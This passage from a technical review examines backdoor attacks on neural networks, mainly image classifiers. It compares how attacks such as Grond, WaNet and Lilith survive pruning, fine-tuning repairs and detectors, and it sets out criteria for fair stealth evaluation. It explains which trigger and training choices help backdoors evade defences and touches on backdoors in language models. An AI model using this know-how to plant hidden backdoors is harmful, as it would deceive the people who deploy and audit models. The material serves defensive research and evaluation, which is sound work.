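where $w_j$ holds the last layer's weights for class $j$. (The condition leaves out the layer's constant terms.) They run the search for every class and express the size of each shift in standard deviations from the average. A class with an unusually small shift is probably the attacker's target. The repair then trains the network to give the correct label even after that shift.

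On CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.35 for BadNets, −2.62 for LIRA and −2.91 for WaNet. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48, and with ten classes no score can go below −3. The small triggers of LIRA and WaNet therefore made the target class stand out more than BadNets' patch did. WaNet also scored lower than BadNets on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, but LIRA scored higher than BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet. After the repair, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.88% for BadNets and below 1% for both WaNet and LIRA.

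Trigger size can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues gave AdvDoor the same trigger as Grond, and Tajalli and colleagues put that trigger's L2 norm at 1.62. WaNet's norm is similar, at 1.42, yet after pruning AdvDoor had a mean ASR of 44.6% and WaNet had 2.6%. AdvDoor may need less extra amplification because its trigger is made from target-class features, which a clean network already responds to. The conjecture is more plausible for triggers without this advantage.

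None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the trigger's size, because the attacks also differ in pattern, training procedure and sometimes labels. A direct test would train networks on one pattern, such as a fixed noise overlay, at several strengths, with the same architecture, labels and poisoning rate. It would compare only networks with similar ASRs before repair. The researchers would measure TAC and amplification, subtract the values for a clean network, and then apply the same repairs to every network. If the conjecture is right, amplification should rise and the ASR after repair should fall as the overlay gets fainter. Repeating the test with a pattern made from target-class features would show whether the pattern's content changes this relationship.

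### What protects Grond

The Grond attack combines a trigger made from target-class features with training altered to spread the backdoor across the network's weights. Xu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 with an InceptionNeXt network.

| Version | ASR, no repair | ASR after CLP | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with ordinary training | 96.81% | 96.57% | 2.37% |
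| Trigger with altered training | 96.86% | 96.87% | 92.02% |

Almost all of the backdoor's protection against FT-SAM came from the altered training. The CLP results don't show how much the altered training contributed, because pruning failed both with and without it. CLP did work against much the same trigger on other networks with ordinary training. It reduced AdvDoor's success rate to 6.13% on ResNet18. In the experiment that added the trigger to images of other classes, it also reduced a clean-label attack's success rate from 90.78% to 5.84% when the number of those images was close to zero.

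However, altered training does not protect every trigger from repair. When the perturbations were calculated separately for each image, FT-SAM cut the ASR from 69.33% to 24.56%, while Grond's universal pattern kept an ASR of 80.07% under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues also added the altered training to existing attacks and tested them against ANP. The training helped BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend considerably, but made little difference to the faint triggers of WaNet, BppAttack and IAD, which most needed protection from repair.

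The result also depends on the victim's architecture and on the surrogate network the attacker uses to calculate the trigger. The next table gives Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 after three fine-tuning methods.

| Victim | Surrogate | No repair | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 95.31% | 78.42% | 14.53% | 92.68% |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.10% | 95.14% | 76.51% | 90.58% |
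| DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | 95.62% | 23.88% | 48.14% | 88.94% |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 81.07% | 16.91% | 54.76% | 71.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet18 | 96.23% | 71.07% | 95.41% | 97.67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | 92.61% | 71.17% | 92.13% | 68.72% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet18 | 91.83% | 2.17% | 91.67% | 3.82% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24% | 90.14% | 97.21% | 97.29% |

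FT-SAM removed most of the backdoor from DenseNet121 whichever surrogate the attacker used. On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, it nearly eliminated Grond when the surrogate was ResNet18, but not when the surrogate had the victim's own architecture. The altered training was the same in both cases, so a poorly matched trigger can undo the protection that this training gives the backdoor. On vision transformers, where the attackers doubled the limit on the trigger's pixel changes to 16/255, the ASR stayed above 85% after FT-SAM, FST and ordinary fine-tuning.

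Changing the labels of the poisoned images made the results erratic. FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR from 100% to zero at a 5% poisoning rate, but only to 99.04% at 0.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that false labels disturb what the network learns about the other classes, which makes the backdoor less stealthy. If so, heavier poisoning would disturb that learning more, which fits these results.

AdvDoor's result on ImageNet200 also limits the conclusions we can draw from the ablation. With ordinary training, AdvDoor kept a 98.90% attack success rate after the shortened FT-SAM, slightly more than Grond, so on that dataset its trigger needed no altered training to survive this repair. I-BAU still reduced AdvDoor's success rate much further than Grond's, to 61.31% against 87.75%.

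### A training filter that failed against class features

Confusion training (CT) looks for poisoned images before the defender trains the final model. The defender trains a temporary network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning what birds or lorries look like. An ordinary trigger never appears in the clean images, so the network still learns to connect it with the target class. CT therefore flags the training images whose given labels the temporary network predicts.

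Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of clean images that CT wrongly flagged in the Grond test.

| Poisoning rate | BadNets found | Adap-Patch found | Grond found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 of 2,500 | 1,808 of 2,500 | 2,499 of 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 2.5% | 1,250 of 1,250 | 1,088 of 1,250 | 115 of 1,250 | 14.8% |
| 1% | 500 of 500 | 494 of 500 | 208 of 500 | 13.5% |
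| 0.5% | 250 of 250 | 160 of 250 | 90 of 250 | 13.5% |
| 0.3% | 150 of 150 | 86 of 150 | 29 of 150 | 12.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, CT flagged 9.2% of Grond's poisoned images and 14.8% of the clean ones, so a random selection of the same size would have caught more poisoned images. Removing everything CT flagged would have left 1,135 poisoned images, and 500 were enough for Grond to reach an attack success rate of 93.51%.

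Grond's success against CT comes from its trigger, because CT trains its own network and the attacker's altered training plays no part. Xu and colleagues argue that the trigger consists of target-class features, so the random labels disrupt it along with the features of real birds. Here, a tactic that makes a trigger hard to see also defeats a detector that ignores its appearance.

The explanation doesn't account for the near-perfect detection at 5%. At that rate, half of the bird images carry the trigger, compared with a quarter at 2.5%, and perhaps that is enough for the network to learn the trigger despite the random labels. Detection also varies with no clear pattern at the lower poisoning rates, which suggests that repeating the test could give different numbers. The team shortened one stage of CT to save time, so the full method might do better.

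### One trigger in training, others in use

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone who only poisons data. The training set contains a single trigger, but the attacker later uses variants the network has never seen, which look different but produce similar activations. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and relabelled, the original trigger had an ASR of 99.5% and the variants averaged 97.1%. Variants drawn at random from the same restricted range of patterns, with no check on their activations, averaged 75.0%. Variants from outside that range did no better than chance, at 10.1%.

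The July 2026 preprint reports that IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP and Beatrix (which looks for unusual correlations between activations) performed close to chance against Lilith. STRIP's entropy scores for clean and triggered images overlapped heavily, and spectral signatures separated the two poorly. Unlike Grond, Lilith does not need control over training.

Lilith's triggers are larger than they may look. Their average squared change per value is 0.0033, which on a CIFAR-10 image would give an L2 norm of about 3.2, slightly more than that of the BadNets patch. Their largest change to any one value is much smaller than the patch's, at 0.106 on average. Lilith also relabels its poisoned images in the default test, so someone who compared the images with their labels could notice the mismatch.

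Feng and colleagues tested the attack against repair methods. Methods that clean the input left much of the backdoor working. FST and two methods that change how the network learns its features suppressed the attack's variants more strongly, but often reduced clean accuracy more. Their stronger effect fits how the attack works, since all the variants depend on the same region of the network's feature space. Feng and colleagues did not test the pruning methods ANP or CLP, so their results don't show whether pruning can remove the backdoor.

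## What counts as evidence that a backdoor is hard to detect

Papers on backdoors use "stealthy" for three claims: that people have trouble seeing the trigger, that a particular detector missed the backdoor, and that the backdoor leaves little trace anywhere in the images, activations or weights. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

*WaNet* (2021) reports a viewing test in which people who knew how its image-warping trigger worked still accepted 38.6% of the warped traffic signs as genuine, so the trigger is fairly hard to see. FeatureRE nonetheless flagged 18 of 20 WaNet networks by finding the backdoor in their activations. Neural Cleanse missed 12 of 20, but given FeatureRE's result, those misses don't show that the networks were free of traces.

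The viewing test is also weaker evidence than it may look. *WaNet* compares the 38.6% of warped signs that participants missed with the 50% expected from guessing. But participants were wrong on 28% of all the images, half of which were genuine, so they must have flagged only about 17% of the genuine signs. They flagged 61% of the warped ones, so they did far better than guessing. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Twenty participants tried to pick the image with the trigger from groups of five and were wrong nearly 80% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

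No experiment can fully establish that a backdoor is hard to detect by every method, because someone may always think of another measurement. Tajalli and colleagues therefore treat overall stealthiness as unobservable and instead measure particular traces that a backdoor leaves. A proof can show that whole classes of detector will fail, but Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for detectors that can read the weights covers only a narrow kind of network.

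### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues compared 76 ResNet18 networks, each backdoored by one of ten attacks. They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette). They ran the tenth, DFBA, once per dataset because it edits a trained network's weights and uses no poisoned data.

They measured the change to the image in ten ways, including the L_p norms, SSIM and LPIPS. In feature space, they used three measures of how far triggered images stand apart from clean ones in the next-to-last layer. The silhouette score treats all triggered images as one cluster, which can mislead. WaNet's triggered images, for example, form separate groups according to their original class. The team therefore added a measure called CDBI, which compares each group with the clean images of the target class:

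$$\frac{S(B)+S(P_c)}{\|\mu_B-\mu_{P_c}\|_2}$$

Here $B$ is the set of clean target-class images, $P_c$ is the set of triggered images that came from class $c$, $\mu$ is the centre of a group, and $S$ is the average distance of its members from that centre. CDBI averages this ratio over the original classes. A high value means the groups overlap and the footprint is small. The remaining feature measure, DSWD, quantifies how far the trigger shifts the whole distribution of activations.

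In parameter space, they used trigger-activated change (TAC) and UCLC, the weight-based estimate that CLP uses to choose which channels to prune. TUP, the score used earlier to compare BadNets with Narcissus, combines TAC and UCLC.

The table gives each attack's average rank by footprint size among all networks trained on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
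|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. BppAttack barely changes the image, but it is among the most conspicuous attacks in parameter space. DFST, the only attack here whose trigger is meant to look natural, has nearly the largest footprint in both input space and feature space. The input-space measures don't capture whether DFST's sunset effect looks plausible, but its large footprint in feature space is a disadvantage for the attacker.

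Grond is the most balanced of the ten attacks. In their 2025 review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues called it stealthy in all three spaces, but its input footprint is close to the middle of the range. Its lead in parameter space depends on the metric, and its training damps channels that score high on one of them, UCLC. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained Grond, it beat the comparison networks every time on UCLC and on TUP, which includes UCLC as a factor. Its values overlapped with those of the comparison networks on TAC, which doesn't include UCLC.

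### What a correlation of −0.28 means

Tajalli and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and compared the rankings to see whether the measures agree. A rank correlation is +1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation over all pairs of measures, first within each dataset and then with the datasets combined. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the combined figure.

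| Measures compared | Within datasets | Combined | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

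A correlation of −0.28 is too weak to predict how a particular attack will look in the weights. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the network with the smaller input footprint in a random pair has the larger parameter footprint about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The figures do support one practical conclusion, that a small change to the image is no evidence of a small trace in the weights. That conclusion requires only that the correlation between the two isn't clearly positive, and the upper end of the interval for the combined correlation is 0.07.

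These results don't establish the stronger claim that hiding a trigger from people makes it more conspicuous inside the network. The uncertainty interval includes zero. Tajalli and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole attacks, because the eight networks that share an attack aren't independent, and with only ten attacks the uncertainty is large. The attacks also differ in much more than trigger size. Showing that shrinking a trigger enlarges its trace in the weights would require varying the strength of one trigger while holding everything else fixed.

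The averaging may also hide a stronger pattern. Ranking the ten attacks by the input and parameter columns of the table of positions gives a correlation of about −0.75, which is stronger because averaging over measures and datasets first removes much of the noise. But this figure describes only ten attacks, which researchers picked for their variety, and Grond and DFBA would be unusual in any collection.

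Part of the pattern may come from how the measures work. The L1 norm and TUP have the clearest negative correlation between spaces, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. TUP divides by a clean network's response so that triggers don't score high just because they are large, but this may overcorrect and give large triggers an advantage.

### Backdoors that the network never learned

If a network fails to learn a backdoor, it contains no trace of one, so a failed attack can look like a well-hidden backdoor. BppAttack on Imagenette is an extreme example.

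| | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 73.6% | 1.02% |
| Silhouette score | 0.607 | 0.227 |
| DSWD | 1.34 | 0.040 |
| UCLC | 8.82 | 5.19 |
| TAC | 59.2 | 0.394 |
| TUP | 13.9 | 1.56 |

At the lower poisoning rate, BppAttack stops working and every footprint inside the network shrinks. TAC falls by a factor of 150, and UCLC drops slightly below the clean network's 5.31. These figures alone could make the failed attack look extremely stealthy. The trigger is the same in both columns, so its input footprint doesn't change.

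Attacks that partly fail also distort the comparison. When Tajalli and colleagues ran WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two runs with the lowest ASR had TUP scores of 5.5 and 6.6, while the other three scored between 8.9 and 9.6. The attack and its settings were the same in every run, and the footprint was smaller in those two only because the network had learned the trigger less well.

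To check whether failed attacks explained their main results, the researchers dropped the 15 of 76 networks with an ASR below 60%. The same attacks still had the smallest footprint in each space. The combined input–parameter correlation moved from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks had not produced the disagreement, although the new interval still included zero. The feature–parameter correlation fell from +0.35 to +0.29, which suggests that some of the agreement between those two spaces came from failed attacks leaving little trace in either.

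Raising the cut-off to 80% removed 25 networks and left only one each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so the team retrained each of these attacks 14 more times on CIFAR-10. Every Grond run had an ASR of at least 80%, and the lowest ASR for Adap-Patch was 71.5%. Adap-Patch kept its lead on the silhouette score and CDBI, but not on DSWD. The small footprints therefore recur across training runs. However, the 28 comparison networks came only from BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, and did not include closer rivals such as Adap-Blend and Narcissus.

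BppAttack and DFBA both succeed often while changing the image very little. But the attacks that leave the smallest traces inside the network mostly succeed less often. The smallest trace in feature space comes from an Adap-Patch network with an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.6%.

### Do footprints predict what defences catch?

Footprints matter little unless defences can use them, so Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP, spectral signatures and CLP. They correlated each footprint with each defence's results, controlling for the dataset and for each attack's original ASR, since a weak attack is easy to repair whatever its footprint.

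Defences that look for a trigger in the image tended to do worse when the attack left a small footprint in the input. Detectors that use activations tended to do worse when the footprint was small in feature space, and pruning and repair methods when it was small in parameter space. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

This is roughly what we would expect if the measures capture something real, but the test is exploratory. Sixteen measures and ten defences give up to 160 pairs, about eight of which would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. A defence's failure is also poor evidence that there is no footprint, because the defence may have a badly chosen threshold.

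### What a fair test needs

Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only nine reported any measure of how stealthy the attacks were. The newest of the five attacks used most often in these papers was SIG, from 2021. A defence can therefore look strong because it was tested only on old, visible triggers. If a new attack is then tested only against defences tuned to those triggers, it can look stealthy for that reason alone.

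#### Detectors that the attacker did not plan for

An attack built to fool one kind of detector should also be tested against other kinds. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend were designed to keep the activations of triggered inputs close to those of clean inputs, so testing them against activation clustering mostly confirms that the design works. Xu and colleagues recommend also testing every new attack against defences that work on the model's weights.

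Testing against one such defence isn't enough, because results vary so much between studies. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reports that CLP defended well against both of these attacks, although it noticeably lowered accuracy. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, Adap-Blend still had an attack success rate of 99.62% after CLP was applied.

#### Detectors and attacks that adapt

Defenders can adjust their detectors once an attack is published. For example, IBD-PSC might have caught many of the Grond images it missed if it had flagged unusually unstable predictions as well as unusually stable ones. If reversing a threshold is enough to catch an attack, the attack isn't hard to detect in any lasting sense. Some detectors already target attacks designed to avoid detection. *TED-LaST* (2025), for example, presents a detector for attacks that manipulate the signals that STRIP and similar methods rely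 on.

A fair test of a defence needs an attacker who knows how the defence works. About 58% of the papers in the 2025 review considered such an attacker. (The review's introduction describes these tests as almost never done, which doesn't match its own count.) *TrojanZoo* (2020) adapted one attack to each of four defences, including STRIP, and the adapted version did much better every time. Larger triggers made the adaptation more effective because they gave the optimiser more to adjust. An attacker who uses a very small trigger may therefore be less able to evade a known detector.

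#### False alarms

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. In a test described in *SecurityNet* (2023), Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of publicly available CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The researchers examined the reconstructed triggers and judged these to be false alarms. At the CIFAR-10 rate, Neural Cleanse would flag about four of every 20 clean networks, almost as many as the five of 20 it flagged among networks backdoored with Grond.

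A detector's false-alarm rate also determines whether its warnings are usable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 public models contain a backdoor and a detector catches nine of them. If its false-alarm rate is 20.9%, it also flags 207 of the 990 clean models, so only about 4% of its warnings are correct.

Comparisons between detectors are fairer when all of them run at the same false-alarm rate, so *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) sets a target of 5%. But a rate measured on one set of clean models may not hold for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests language models with a detector and sets its threshold just above the scores of one group of clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

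Repairs also need to be tested on clean models, because a defender may apply them to a model that never had a backdoor. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the repair methods NAD and I-BAU lowered clean models' accuracy by between 20 and 31 percentage points on average. The paper's own method tests for a backdoor before making repairs. It wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average.

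#### Success rates, settings and repeated runs

Every stealth figure should appear beside the ASR of the same network. In another example from the 2025 review, Neural Cleanse and BAN caught few Narcissus and AdvDoor backdoors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but both attacks had a low ASR there, so this is weak evidence of stealth. On other data, Narcissus evaded the detectors even when it worked, which is much better evidence.

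Attacks should also be compared at the same poisoning rate. In a 2023 comparison of published attacks, Abad and colleagues found rates from 0.5% to 50%. An attack tested at 0.5% can avoid a training-data filter much more easily than one tested at 50%, but it is also less likely to work.

Single runs can also mislead. The 2025 review repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence, and for more than half of the defences, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely between runs. In Tajalli and colleagues' repeated runs, UCLC varied by about 17% and ranked four attacks in almost unrelated orders from one seed to the next, while TUP ranked them in the same order every time.

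### Small pictures and convolutional networks

Most of this evidence comes from tiny images. More than 73% of the defence papers in the 2025 review used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. The largest images in Tajalli and colleagues' study are Imagenette photographs shrunk to 80×80 pixels.

The results also depend on the network. About 87% of pairs of attacks had the same order by feature-space footprint on ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional. Only about 68% had the same order on ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, partly because WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed on the transformer. The study has no parameter-space results for transformers because UCLC and TAC measure convolutional channels, which transformers do not have. Researchers would have to define comparable measures for transformer components such as attention heads.

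The silhouette score and CDBI also depend on whether they are calculated from the original activations or from a two-dimensional map of them. Tajalli and colleagues used a map made with t-SNE, a method that does not preserve distances. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CDBI rankings from the map had a correlation of only about 0.5 with rankings from the original activations.

Larger models may also be harder to inspect. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019, funded several teams to build backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods based on weight statistics worked best on small models and performed much worse on large, complex ones. It also reports that detectors built for images often failed on language models.

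The largest gap in the evidence is on natural-looking triggers. Of the ten attacks, only DFST uses one, by restyling the image, and nobody has measured hat, harness or flower triggers in all three spaces.
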